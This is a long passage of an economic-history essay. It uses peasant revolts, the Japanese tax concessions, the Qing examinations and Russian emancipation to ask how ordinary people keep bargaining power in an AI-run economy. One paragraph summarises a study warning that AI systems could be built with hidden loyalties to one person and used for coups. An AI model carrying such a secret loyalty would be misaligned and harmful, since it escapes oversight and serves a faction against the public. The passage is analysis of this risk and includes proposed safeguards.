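Competition for workers weakened the controls on movement. Runaways could find shelter because other landowners wanted workers, and officials on the southern frontier wanted settlers and soldiers. Stanziani writes that a 1635 decree authorized garrison commanders there to let fugitive peasants stay instead of returning them to their owners. The government reversed the decree after landowners petitioned, but the frontier continued to attract people.

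Prussian lords had a similar problem after the Thirty Years' War, when serfs had abandoned most of the farms. The ruler ordered the serfs to return, but years later nobles were still complaining that they had not. He also limited the terms landlords could offer new tenants, and richer landlords ignored the limits. The lords eventually restored serfdom, however, so the bargaining power peasants gained from a labor shortage could be temporary.

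An army of peasants could also refuse to fight other peasants. In February 1917, soldiers of the Petrograd garrison, many of them from villages, stopped firing on crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week.

### Whether rebellion lowered taxes in Japan

Steele and colleagues tested whether resistance won concessions by comparing the domains of Japan's semi-independent lords. Lords set their own tax rates, which in 1868 ranged from 15.6 to 70.5 percent of the assessed rice crop, averaging 38.8 percent. Differences in the cost of war cannot explain this variation, because the regime was at peace for more than two centuries. Steele and colleagues took protests from a chronicle that lists 1,787 in the domains between 1603 and 1868, 497 of them about taxes. They compared tax rates in domains with different histories of protest but similar terrain, location, number of samurai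 and exposure to natural disasters.

An insurrection against taxes was associated with a tax rate 4.7 percentage points lower, and each mass desertion with a rate 3.5 points lower. Petitions made no detectable difference, however many there were, even when backed by threats. In Kuwana, a domain with an average tax rate, a cut of 4.7 points would have cost the lord and his samurai about an eighth of their income from the rice tax.

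Mass desertion worked like a strike. A whole village would leave its fields and camp in a neighboring domain until its lord agreed to negotiate. The lord had strong reason to settle, because the villagers were no longer growing his rice. In September 1690, 1,418 peasants from Nobeoka fled to Takanabe after their lord refused to lower their taxes. The lord of Takanabe mediated, and after ten months their own lord accepted all their demands and they went home.

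The statistical evidence is less solid than these cases suggest. Only 17 domains had an insurrection over taxes, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its effect runs from almost nothing to more than nine points. Without the controls for terrain and location, the estimate shrinks and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for desertions is significant only after also controlling for natural disasters. The tax data come from a single year, so nobody can check whether rates fell after a revolt.

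High taxes probably also provoked revolts, which would hide some of the revolts' success in lowering taxes, so Steele and colleagues regard their estimates as cautious. But a weak lord might have both taxed lightly and failed to prevent uprisings, which would link revolts to low taxes even if lords conceded nothing. Steele and colleagues had no direct measure of each lord's ability to repress and assumed it was similar everywhere.

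Domains with more protests unrelated to taxes, most of them quarrels among villagers, had higher taxes, by about 0.6 points per incident. This fits poorly with the idea that any unrest frightened lords into leniency. Lords may have raised taxes to pay for more policing, or high taxes may have set neighbors against each other.

Villagers could win concessions, but lords punished their leaders for it. After a storm ruined crops in Kakegawa in 1816, protesters won a tax cut, demanded a bigger one and got that too. The lord then had the village leaders executed. He could give up some rice as long as the executions discouraged people in other villages from leading protests.

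### A model of revolt and concessions

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson based a theory of political change on the idea that the rich make concessions when they fear revolution. In a simplified version, the size of a concession depends on inequality and the chance that a revolution would succeed.

Let a society's total income be 1. The rich take a share r, which leaves 1 − r for everyone else. If the others revolt, they succeed with probability p. Success gives them all the income except a share m that the fighting destroys, and failure leaves them with nothing. Either way, taking part costs them c. Revolt is therefore worth p(1 − m) − c on average, and the smallest transfer T that prevents it is

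T = p(1 − m) − c − (1 − r),

or zero if that number is negative.

Suppose the rich take 60 percent of income, a revolt has an 80 percent chance of success, it would destroy 30 percent of income, and taking part costs 5 percent. Then T = 0.56 − 0.05 − 0.40 = 0.11, so the rich have to give up 11 percent of all income to prevent a revolt. If automation raises their share to 95 percent and nothing else changes, T rises to 0.46. In both cases the rest of the population ends up with 51 percent, which is what they could expect from a revolt. Automation changes only how much of that they earn and how much the rich transfer to them.

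If automated policing then cuts the chance of success to 10 percent, a revolt is worth only 2 percent of income. People would rather keep the 5 percent they have, so the rich don't need to pay them anything.

In the model, a revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least (c + 1 − r)/(1 − m). This threshold is 64 percent when the rich take 60 percent of income and 14 percent when they take 95 percent. Automation thus makes people willing to attempt revolts that are much less likely to succeed, but automated policing can make even those hopeless. The rich may have to make very large concessions if machines replace workers while the police and soldiers are still human, but they may never have to make any if automated policing comes first.

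### What the model leaves out

The formula treats everyone outside the elite as one person who decides whether to revolt, but real people have to coordinate, which is why leaders and public signals matter so much. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) argues that coordination is harder with personalized news feeds than it was with city squares or a single broadcaster, because people no longer know what everyone else has seen. Low coordination lowers p even if the police do nothing.

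The model also assumes that a transfer, once agreed, continues. Suppose the conditions for a revolt arise in only one year out of ten. The rich then have a reason to pay 0.11 in that year and nothing in the other nine, an average of only 0.011 a year. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that this is why nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote instead of just raising transfers. A vote lets people demand the next transfer when they can no longer revolt. The problem would be worse during a transition to a post-labor order, because people might permanently lose their power to threaten a revolt and would have to get lasting rights before that happened.

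Repression also costs money, and the rich can compare that cost with T. Acemoglu and Robinson's later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, holds that elites may concede democracy when repression is expensive and nobody believes their promises. By the same reasoning, elites who could repress cheaply would concede less, even if revolts could still succeed.

A group's share of income also doesn't show how well its members live. If output grew a hundredfold, people who together received only 5 percent of it could still live well, and many would refuse to risk that on a revolt that could leave them with nothing, however large the expected gain.

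People may also get used to a loss. Ova, an independent researcher, estimates how long a sudden fall in living standards keeps people willing to revolt:

k = (1/γ) ln(Δ/ε).

Here Δ is the size of the fall, ε is the smallest gap between what people have and what they are used to that could still make them revolt, and γ is how fast they adapt. If Δ is seven times ε and people get used to half of the fall in 1.4 years, they stay willing to revolt for about four years. If that takes 3.1 years, they stay willing for almost nine. Ova notes that the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 came within about five years of the shocks that set them off. These four successful revolutions are a weak test because they leave out shocks that nobody revolted over. If the idea is right, a labor market that declined over thirty years might never produce the sudden fall that a revolt needs.

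Fear of revolution is also a poor explanation of many differences in redistribution. Ova cites 2019 figures in which the Gini coefficient for income before taxes and transfers was 0.505 in the United States and 0.512 in Finland. After taxes and transfers, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. He adopts Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires, but Finns were hardly closer to revolution than Americans were in 2019. The memory of Finland's 1918 civil war may have influenced the institutions built later, but those institutions now depend mostly on elections and strong unions.

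### The argument that states will stop needing people

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this reasoning to AI. It gives three reasons why states came to treat their people better over the last few centuries. Moral ideas changed with the Enlightenment, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states discovered that free, educated and prosperous people made them stronger. AI should make societies richer still, and its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. But states would no longer need healthy and educated workers to compete with each other.

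Drago and Laine think that powerful organizations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. An organization that earns its income from AI loses the first reason, so it would stop investing in schools, wages and welfare. Like Irwin and colleagues, Drago and Laine compare such an organization to an oil state, and the comfortable lives of Kuwait's citizens are evidence against their argument also.

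*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they could not run without human participation. As AI takes over more of the work in each, they need to respond less to what people want. The changes reinforce each other, since firms that do not depend on human workers or customers can lobby for favorable laws, and governments that depend on those firms for revenue have good reason to agree. Each step may look sensible, because an agency or company that kept people in charge of every decision would fall behind its rivals.

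The agrarian record supports part of this argument. The owners of Petrovskoe looked after poor households because they needed labor, but the same need led them to flog serfs and tie them to the estate. Owners who needed nobody's labor would have no reason to flog a worker or chase a runaway. They would still want to protect their property, but they could leave people very free in most other ways and still ignore them when they were hungry.

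Some of the villagers' bargaining methods would also lose more value than others in a post-labor order. When the peasants of Nobeoka walked off their land, their lord lost his harvest, but if people living on transfers left, whoever paid for the transfers would save money. An insurrection could still do damage, at least until automated policing could stop it.

### Surveillance and automated force

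China provides the best early evidence on whether AI helps governments prevent protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues matched records of local unrest in the 2010s with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest. To test whether the systems worked, the researchers looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest. It led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the systems. The companies that won the police contracts then developed more software, including for commercial customers.

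The unrest data came from news reports, so tighter control of the news could explain some of the decline. Facial recognition in the 2010s also did only a small part of police work. It could identify people in a crowd, but officers still had to read reports, decide whom to watch and make arrests.

Governments have more recently used other ways to control people. In June 2022 officials in Henan province turned the health codes on more than a thousand people's phones red, which barred them from travel and public places. The people were not infected, and many were on their way to demand savings that local banks had frozen. Restricting movement this way took far less effort than chasing runaway serfs, but it caused such anger across the country that the authorities punished the officials responsible. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help build and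 promote a tool for monitoring social media. According to the users' own sales material, the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services. The report shows what the tool's makers intended, but not whether it worked.

Surveillance has not made protest impossible. In November 2022 crowds gathered in many Chinese cities to oppose Covid restrictions, and some openly called for the country's leader to resign. People who expected to be punished afterward still protested when they saw others doing it. Police later tracked down participants using phone data. The government dropped most of the restrictions in December, though the spread of the virus and the damage to the economy were also strong reasons to do so.

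Better AI could change this by replacing the elders and headmen whom rulers relied on to know each village. Headmen often led protests, and five-family groups gave the people they monitored a reason to meet, but software would do neither.

AI could matter even more for coups, because coups have always required soldiers to obey. In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners put tanks on the streets of Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed in three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought warn that AI could remove the need for soldiers' obedience. A head of state could have military AI built to obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train systems to have a secret loyalty, which might spread to later systems they helped build. Or a few people could have sole use of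 AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Drago and Laine are less sure that AI would make coups easier. An army of machines needs fewer people to go along with an order, which helps whoever controls it. But programmers could also write limits on its use into its code, and these might bind more tightly than the customs that restrain human officers. Such limits would restrain a general only if he could not have them secretly changed, and the two views agree that this safeguard matters. Davidson and colleagues recommend that military AI obey the law rather than an individual, that outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have exclusive access to the strongest AI.

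### Elections, divided control and sabotage

People who cannot strike may still be able to vote. Pensioners do no paid work and pose no threat of revolution, yet governments in rich democracies find it very difficult to cut their pensions. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although there was no danger that they would overthrow the government. These examples show that people can keep a right, and sometimes gain one, without the bargaining power that Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize.

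Pensioners are weaker evidence about a society where almost nobody works, because they have working children who expect to retire themselves, and they live under governments that also depend on workers. A ruler who canceled an election today would need tax officials, soldiers and engineers to keep coming to work, but he might not need them in an AI-run economy. Court rulings against the government also depend on officials to carry them out. Whether elections and courts remain effective would therefore depend on whose orders the machines follow. A law that made police and military AI follow court orders would be much easier to pass while voters could still enforce their wishes in other ways.

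Divided control of AI would prevent any one group from seizing everything, but it would not by itself help people who control no AI. Rivalry among Russian landlords protected runaways because each landlord wanted more workers. An AI owner who didn't need labor would have no reason to take in someone a rival had mistreated. Japan's lords ruled hundreds of separate domains, yet Steele and colleagues note that peasants there had no allies among the powerful, whereas European peasants could sometimes join forces with discontented nobles.

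Rivalry among the powerful helps ordinary people only if they can give the rivals something they want. Politicians want votes, so real elections would give some owners a reason to side with the public against other owners. A ruler who feared a coup might also welcome popular support, as kings sometimes did when nobles threatened them. If machines could settle the contest without voters or crowds, ordinary people would have no part in it, even if the rivalry were as intense as ever.

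People can commit sabotage without a job or an ally. An AI-run economy would depend on data centers, power lines and a small number of chip factories, and people could damage all of these. Suppose saboteurs had a 50 percent chance of destroying a tenth of all output. Owners who bore the whole loss would pay up to 5 percent of total income to prevent it. A payment of the full 5 percent would double the income of people who had only 5 percent to begin with.

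The threat is harder to use than this calculation suggests. Between 1811 and 1813, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines they blamed for low wages and unemployment. Some employers in Nottinghamshire raised pay for a while. But the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts, made machine-breaking a capital crime and hanged more than a dozen men at York in January 1813, and the machines stayed. Owners of AI could guard their data centers with drones and keep copies of their software in several countries. They would also hesitate to pay without a guarantee that the attacks would stop. A village headman in Japan could promise that his people would return to the fields, but nobody could promise that saboteurs acting alone would stop.

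## Narrow routes into the elite

Young men in Petrovskoe put up with the elders partly because they expected to become elders themselves. Few people in agrarian societies could be so sure of rising, but most of these societies let some outsiders into the elite. Admitting outsiders could stabilize an unequal order by giving people hope, or by turning able men who might have led a revolt into officials. It could also destabilize it, since a man who spent years preparing for a high position and never got one had good reason to be angry.

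### Church, office, army and marriage

The Church took in boys whose low birth would have kept them from knighthood. Thomas Wolsey, a butcher's son from Ipswich, became a cardinal and Henry VIII's chancellor. Priests could not have legitimate sons to inherit their posts, so the posts reopened every generation. Noble families still tended to take the richest posts, and by 1789 nearly every French bishop was a noble.

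In France a rich commoner could buy the office of king's secretary, which made his family noble if he held it for twenty years or died in office. By the 1780s it cost around 120,000 livres, some four hundred years' wages for a laborer. Military service was a cheaper route. Peter the Great's Table of Ranks of 1722 gave hereditary nobility to any Russian commoner who became an officer, although few peasant recruits did. The French crown, by contrast, began in 1781 to require four generations of nobility from most new officers.

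Marriage mainly helped the daughters of rich men enter the elite. A French noble could rescue his estate with the dowry of a merchant's daughter, and their children would be noble because nobility passed through the father. A merchant's son who married a noble's daughter got useful relatives but no title.

### The Chinese examinations

The Qing examinations were open to nearly all men. According to *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015), at least two million men registered for each round of the entry-level examination, which prefectures held twice every three years, and about 30,000 passed. Those who passed joined the gentry. They were exempt from certain taxes and from corporal punishment, and they could earn money by teaching, working as officials' secretaries or managing local affairs.

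He could then try the provincial examination, which took place every three years and qualified men for minor office. Those who passed could go on to the national examination in the capital. More than nine in ten of the highest Qing officials had passed it, but it produced only about 27,000 graduates during the dynasty, or about 100 a year. About 20,000 men a year passed the entry level, so nearly all successful candidates gained a respected place at home rather than a career in government.

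The government limited exam passes with quotas. Each county had a fixed number of places, most often 8, 12, 15 or 20, and each prefecture had extra places that its counties competed for. The quotas set in 1724 lasted until 1851, although the population more than doubled. The government revised them once after the Taiping rebellion, and the new quotas lasted until the exam system ended.

An entry-level candidate had about a 1.5 percent chance of passing in any one round. Men could try as often as they liked, and someone with the same odds each time would have a 14 percent chance of passing within ten attempts (1 − 0.985¹⁰). But only about 2.5 percent of men aged 15 to 49 registered for a given round. Bai and Jia calculate that if all men competed equally, ten attempts would give a man in an average prefecture a 0.27 percent chance. In the mid-nineteenth century, degree holders and their immediate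 families made up about 2 percent of the population.

Most poor families could not spare a son for years of study. By one estimate, based on a single region, a family of five needed about 1.5 acres to support one candidate, and 30 to 40 percent of households had that much. Clans sometimes paid for a promising boy from a poor branch. Clerks copied every essay so examiners could not recognize a candidate's handwriting, but the government also sold some of the lower degrees, including to the donors in the Gansu relief scandal.

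### Hope as a reason to accept inequality

In 1972 the American presidential candidate George McGovern proposed very heavy taxes on large inheritances, and many factory workers who would never have paid them protested. In *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, Benabou and Ok (2001) examined a common explanation for such reactions, which they call the prospect of upward mobility hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people poorer than average oppose lasting redistribution because they or their children may become richer than average.

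This seems to require wishful thinking, since most people cannot move up past most other people. But Benabou and Ok showed that a majority can be poorer than average today and still be right to expect above-average incomes for its children. Suppose a society has 100 families with one child each:

| Families | Income now | What the children become | Children's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 poor | 10 | 25 poor, 5 middle | 15 |
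| 50 middle | 40 | 5 poor, 35 middle, 10 rich | 52 |
| 20 rich | 115 | 10 middle, 10 rich | 77.5 |

The number of families in each rank stays the same, and the average income is 46 in both generations. Families would vote 80 to 20 to share this year's income equally. If they cared only about expected income, they would vote 70 to 30 against sharing their children's income equally, because the middle families expect 52 for their children and would get 46 under equal sharing.

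The result depends on extra parental income raising a child's expected income by less as families get richer. Having middle-income rather than poor parents adds 37 to a child's expected income, while having rich rather than middle-income parents adds only 25.5, even though the second gap in parents' income is much larger. Middle-income families must also be willing to take a risk, because four in five of their children will still have below-average incomes. If a family values each doubling of income equally, it will value its child's prospects the same as a guaranteed income of about 43, so it will prefer the equal share of 46.

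This kind of caution seems to prevail in practice. In American survey data, Benabou and Ok found that a majority could expect above-average incomes if they looked about twenty years ahead, but that the wish for insurance against bad luck probably outweighed this hope. Their 1998 draft was more favorable to the hypothesis. Checchi and Filippin (2003) found support for it in a laboratory experiment that partly controlled for attitudes to risk.

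The hypothesis fits agrarian societies badly because they had so few middle positions. In a society with only two ranks of constant size, peasants' children can expect more than the average income only if they are more likely to join the elite than the elite's own children are to stay in it. Even a fair lottery for elite places would give them an expected income equal to the average, which equal sharing would give them without the risk. Realistic hope of rising may have mattered to small landowners who could afford to educate a son, but it cannot explain why landless laborers accepted the hierarchy, unless they badly overestimated their chances.

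### When other people get ahead

People often do not know their own chances and judge them by what happens to others. The economist Albert Hirschman compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the right lane starts moving, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect to move soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, they begin to suspect cheating, and some will cross the line between the lanes. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, call the early pleasure in other people's progress the tunnel effect and describe tolerance for inequality as "like a credit that falls due".

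In a 1961 survey in the slums of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half the respondents said their own situation had worsened over the past five years, and another three in ten said it had not changed. Yet most thought industrial growth had helped people like them, usually pointing to jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found. Observers of Mexico in the early 1960s similarly attributed its long political calm to hope, but in 1968 soldiers shot protesting students in Mexico City.

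The tunnel effect needs growth, or at least visible movement. Most agrarian economies grew too slowly to provide much of either, but an examination graduate's rise was visible. If one boy from a county passed, thousands of families knew of someone like them who had risen, and the next examination round was never more than a couple of years away. Hirschman also noted that people who rise partway can be the most discontented, because they have gained wealth but the old elite refuses to accept them. Many well-off French lawyers and merchants were in that position in 1789.

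### How China closed its route

By 1900 many Chinese intellectuals blamed the examinations for their country's weakness, since candidates studied the Confucian classics rather than science or engineering. The court planned to phase the examinations out over ten years. But reformers credited Japan's 1905 victory over Russia to Japanese schools, and that September the court abolished the examinations outright.

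Bai and Jia used the fixed quotas to test whether abolishing the examinations in 1905 led people to join the revolution. Prefectures with more places per person lost more, so if abolition had this effect, revolutionary activity should have risen more in those prefectures. They traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined any of six revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906, and compared 262 prefectures before and after the abolition. The method accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for anything that affected a whole province in a given year.

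After China abolished the civil service exam in 1905, having one standard deviation more quota per person, or about twice as many places, raised a prefecture's chance of producing any revolutionary in a given year by 7.7 percentage points. This was about 48 percent of the average chance, which was about 16 percent. Before 1905, prefectures with high and low quotas had shown no difference in trend. In 1911, when the dynasty fell, one standard deviation more quota was associated with a chance of an early uprising about 5 points higher, or a third of the average.

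To check whether high-quota prefectures were simply more rebellious or more nationalist, Bai and Jia looked at the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901, another violent movement against foreign influence but one unrelated to the examinations. Quotas did not predict where it took place, which makes it unlikely that high-quota places were more violent in general. This result is weaker evidence about educated young men, because most Boxers were landless peasants.

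Quotas could also be related to another factor that began to matter in 1905, such as political connections. Bai and Jia therefore used two sources of variation in quotas that should have had no other link with revolution. One was the number of small rivers in a prefecture, holding their total length constant. Officials tended to draw counties around small rivers, and every county got a quota, so more small rivers meant more places. The other was how much a prefecture's success in the national examination had changed shortly before 1425, when the Ming first introduced quotas. A few gifted students in those years could have raised a prefecture's quota for centuries. Estimates based on these two sources were about twice as large as the original estimate.

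The researchers also considered other reasons why abolition might have led to revolution. Other humiliations, such as the defeat by Japan in 1895, did not have a similar effect, as they should have if people saw abolition as a sign that the state was failing. The number of higher graduates and officials from a prefecture should have mattered if the angry men were those who already held degrees, but only the entry-level quota did. Students who had gone to Japan made a prefecture more revolutionary both before and after 1905. The remaining explanation was that abolition angered commoners who had hoped to enter the gentry. The new system favored men with foreign schooling, which few commoners could afford, and quotas became much weaker predictors of where new high-level recruits came from.

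The largest revolutionary group, the Revolutionary Alliance, was founded in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition, which makes the abolition's effect harder to isolate. Bai and Jia found that quotas did not predict who joined in July and August but did predict who joined afterward. This supports a link to the abolition, though two months is a short period for comparison. Even if all 1,277 revolutionaries had been former candidates, they would have been fewer than one in 1,500 of the men who registered for a single round of the exam. The abolition clearly did not drive most candidates to revolt, but it may have supplied some of the revolution's organizers. Hu Hanmin, one of the movement's leaders, later asked, "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?"

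The effect was weaker in prefectures where people spoke several dialects. Bai had found that tremors had a stronger effect in such prefectures, perhaps because a tremor also works as a shared signal. A failed career gives people only a motive, but they still have to find each other.

Abolishing the examinations also changed how the existing gentry behaved. According to Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Making of Bad Gentry*, local gentry collected extra taxes to pay for local services, and they could lose their chance of a higher degree if they were corrupt. Once there were no more degrees to win, they had less reason to be honest. After the abolition, protests against local elites increased more in prefectures where the prospects of rising had been better. Protests are an indirect measure of misrule, since villagers were also paying new taxes for schools and police. But if Hao and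 colleagues are right, the chance to rise further had restrained the gentry, which benefited even peasants who never sat an examination.

The Qing dynasty fell in February 1912, but landlords went on collecting rent from tenants for more than thirty years afterward. Closing the examination route into office contributed to the end of the dynasty and of a particular kind of scholar-official, but much less directly to the end of the rural hierarchy.

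### Losing a route and never having one

These results show that taking away a route into the elite can be dangerous, but not that a society without one is less stable. Tokugawa Japan had no examination that could make a peasant a samurai, and it lasted about as long as the Qing.

The threshold model of revolt can show why closing a route might matter more than lacking one. Suppose that a man who joins a revolt gives up a chance p of a prize worth W to him. He then needs n others to have joined, where

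n ≥ H/(v − pW) − 1.

Suppose the punishment H is 100, the gain from defiance v is 40, and the prize for passing the examinations W is also 100. A candidate with a 14 percent chance of passing needs three others to join him before defiance is worthwhile. A peasant who has never studied needs two, with or without the examinations. Once the examinations are abolished, the candidate also needs only two.

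On this reasoning, the examinations restrained only those who took part in them. The candidates were also the people best able to write a manifesto or run a secret society. After 1905 they could resent both the lost chance and the ten or twenty years many of them had spent memorizing texts that were suddenly worth very little. The wasted years would have increased v. People who had never had a route into the elite would not have had this second grievance.

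Examinations meant to prevent rebellion can also produce rebels. Hong Xiuquan failed the entry-level examination several times before he founded the Taiping movement, though most men who failed tried again or became village teachers. Bai and Jia found no relationship between a place's examination quota and how many Boxers it had, whereas one might expect fewer Boxers in high-quota places if open examinations had calmed whole districts. The examinations may have done little to calm or provoke peasants.

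### Too many people for too few positions

Hong's career fits a theory that the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). Goldstone argued that population growth destabilized agrarian states in several ways at once. Food prices rose, wages fell, and governments with fixed taxes ran short of money. Landed families had more surviving children and some commoners grew rich, while the number of offices and estates hardly changed, so more people competed for each elite position. Goldstone used the theory to explain the English civil war, the fall of the Ming and the French Revolution, among other crises.

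The scientist Peter Turchin developed the theory further and applied it to modern countries. He calls the excess of elite aspirants over elite positions "elite overproduction". In his view the poor seldom make revolutions by themselves, because they need organization, and disappointed members of the elite can provide it. He summarizes the danger in an index of political stress:

Ψ = M × E × S,

where M measures popular hardship and readiness to mobilize, E competition within the elite, and S the state's financial weakness and loss of trust. If each of these doubles, the index rises eightfold. If one of them is close to zero, the index stays low however high the others are.

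Multiplying the three terms reflects the idea that a crisis needs all of them, but neither that formula nor the weights can be derived from history. Adding the terms, or giving one more weight, could change which decades look dangerous. The measures of elite competition are also indirect. Turchin notes that the United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. This could mean that too many people wanted elite careers, or that a more complicated economy needed more lawyers. Pay is better evidence. About a quarter of reported starting salaries for law graduates were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many graduates therefore missed the jobs they had trained for.

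Turchin also observes that many revolutionary leaders were lawyers, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. But lawyers are common among politicians of every kind, including those that revolutions overthrow. To show that surplus lawyers cause revolutions, researchers would have to compare countries with many surplus lawyers that stayed peaceful with those that did not.

China offers a partial test of the theory that a surplus of aspirants to the elite leads to rebellion. Its examination quotas were fixed, so the number of men for each place rose steadily as the population grew. The Taiping rebellion came after more than a century of this, as the theory would predict. But nearly all candidates had failed in every round for generations without a rebellion on that scale. A surplus of aspirants may therefore make a crisis worse without determining when it happens.

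In the anniversary edition of his book, which a reader quoted to Turchin, Goldstone said he had underestimated ideology as an early cause of revolution. People who are worse off may only grumble unless they believe a story of injustice that includes whom to blame and what could replace the present order. Hong's story came to him in visions after he failed one of his civil service exams. Measures based on wages, degrees and debt would not detect beliefs like his.

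### Freed serfs who expected more

Raising hopes can cause unrest even when people's position improves. Alexander II freed the landlords' serfs in 1861 partly because he feared that they would otherwise free themselves. In *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015), the political scientists Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen compared disturbances among landlords' serfs with those among other peasants, such as those on state land, who were covered by separate reforms at different times. Disturbances among the former serfs increased sharply after emancipation.

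The terms of freedom help explain this. Former serfs owed their lords labor or dues for at least two more years. They then had to pay for their land over 49 years, and in many places the lord kept part of the land they had farmed. Local nobles had a large say in carrying out the reform. At Bezdna, in Kazan province, a literate peasant named Anton Petrov studied the statute and announced that it gave the serfs full freedom and the land at once. Thousands gathered to protect him, and soldiers killed dozens of them.

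Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen attribute the unrest to disappointment with the reform and to a new belief that acting together could win more. Former serfs may also have rebelled because they had less to fear from lords, who had just lost much of their power to punish. Officials were watching former serfs closely for trouble in 1861, so they may have recorded incidents among them that they would have ignored elsewhere.

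The Russian serfs had gained less than they expected, while the Chinese candidates had lost something they were counting on. Both groups compared their situation with what they thought they had been promised. A villager whose parents and grandparents had never expected to leave their rank could not make that comparison. Russia's social order survived the unrest after emancipation, as did most noble estates.

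### Graduates whom AI displaces

Turchin applied his theory to AI in an essay on ChatGPT. He compared displaced workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them. Horses had no power to resist, while American men without college degrees had a little, and their real wages stagnated from the late 1970s. People with advanced degrees have more power because they have the skills and connections to organize. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work, and warned that unemployed graduates with large debts could form radical groups within about a decade. He suggested that governments could create jobs for them and stop wealth from flowing upward, but doubted that American politics could manage this in time.

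The evidence so far shows that the route into white-collar work is narrowing. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, roughly 4 percent below the trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while it hardly changed in other industries.

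AI is probably not the only cause. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the gap. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) says that finance, information and business services began losing jobs in late 2022, before AI could do much office work, although their output kept growing. The pre-pandemic trend might also have slowed without any shock.

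Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Workforce in motion*. They think the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in health care, construction and management. About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. A law graduate who retrains as a nurse would have a secure income, but she might still feel she had lost the career she borrowed money for. Turchin's theory covers people like her as well as the unemployed.

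Unlike the abolition of 1905, a slow decline in hiring comes without an announcement. Each applicant is rejected separately and may blame herself, as a client does when a patron drops her. The tunnel effect could last for a while because older colleagues still hold good jobs, but it could turn into anger once it is obvious that firms will not replace those colleagues when they retire. Gina Raimondo, who co-founded RAISE US, warned in an interview with Boak (2026), *AI is plowing through the workplace*, that job losses could become large enough to destabilize American democracy.

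Graduates who rebelled, like any other rebels, would be most dangerous before machines replaced police and soldiers. The danger from surplus aspirants should also fade eventually, because it depends on people still preparing for elite careers. Once parents stopped expecting their children to become lawyers, for example, those children would no longer spend twenty years training for a career they then failed to enter.

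### Whether contests could replace careers

In L Rudolf L's best case, people are free to pursue their ambitions in local social and political games. Some contests should survive AI because people want to see other people compete. Computers have been better at chess than the best humans since the 1990s, but millions of people still play and watch it. The number of contests can grow, so a town with one richest family can also have a best runner, a best singer and a best gardener.

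Fame does not bring much power, however. The Roman charioteer Diocles won almost 36 million sesterces in the second century, when a senator needed a fortune of one million, but his victories did not give him a say in government. Contests also bring crowds together. In 532 the supporters of rival chariot teams in Constantinople joined forces, burned much of the city center and proclaimed a new emperor. The emperor Justinian's troops reportedly killed about 30,000 people in the hippodrome. A ruler who gives people teams to cheer for may also give them a group that already knows how to act together, which the displaced office worker lacks.

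Political office would offer real power if elections stayed meaningful. The United States has about half a million elected positions, or about one for every sixty white-collar jobs, though most are local and many are part-time. Filling more offices by lot, as ancient Athens did, would spread them more widely. It would also avoid creating failed aspirants, since no one has to prepare for a lottery.

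Contests could also make the rich pay for their position. Hirschman mentions anthropologists who thought that fiestas and expensive honorary posts in Mexican villages reduced envy, because wealthy villagers had to spend heavily to be respected. Owners in a post-labor order could similarly compete to fund festivals or parks. This would make their wealth easier for others to accept, but it would not help anyone else become an owner.

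Most people who passed the Chinese examinations never held office, which suggests that a contest for status can matter a great deal to people if it comes with some real privileges. A government could run a similar examination with shares in automated companies as prizes. Candidates would study material with no economic use, but the essays on the classics that Qing candidates wrote also had little technical value. The Qing court abolished the examinations because it needed people with modern training to compete with other states. A government with an AI-run economy would not have that need, so it could keep such an examination going indefinitely. The shares would have to come from their owners, though, who would probably agree only if they feared the candidates or if voters could force them to.

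## Groups that lived on hereditary stipends

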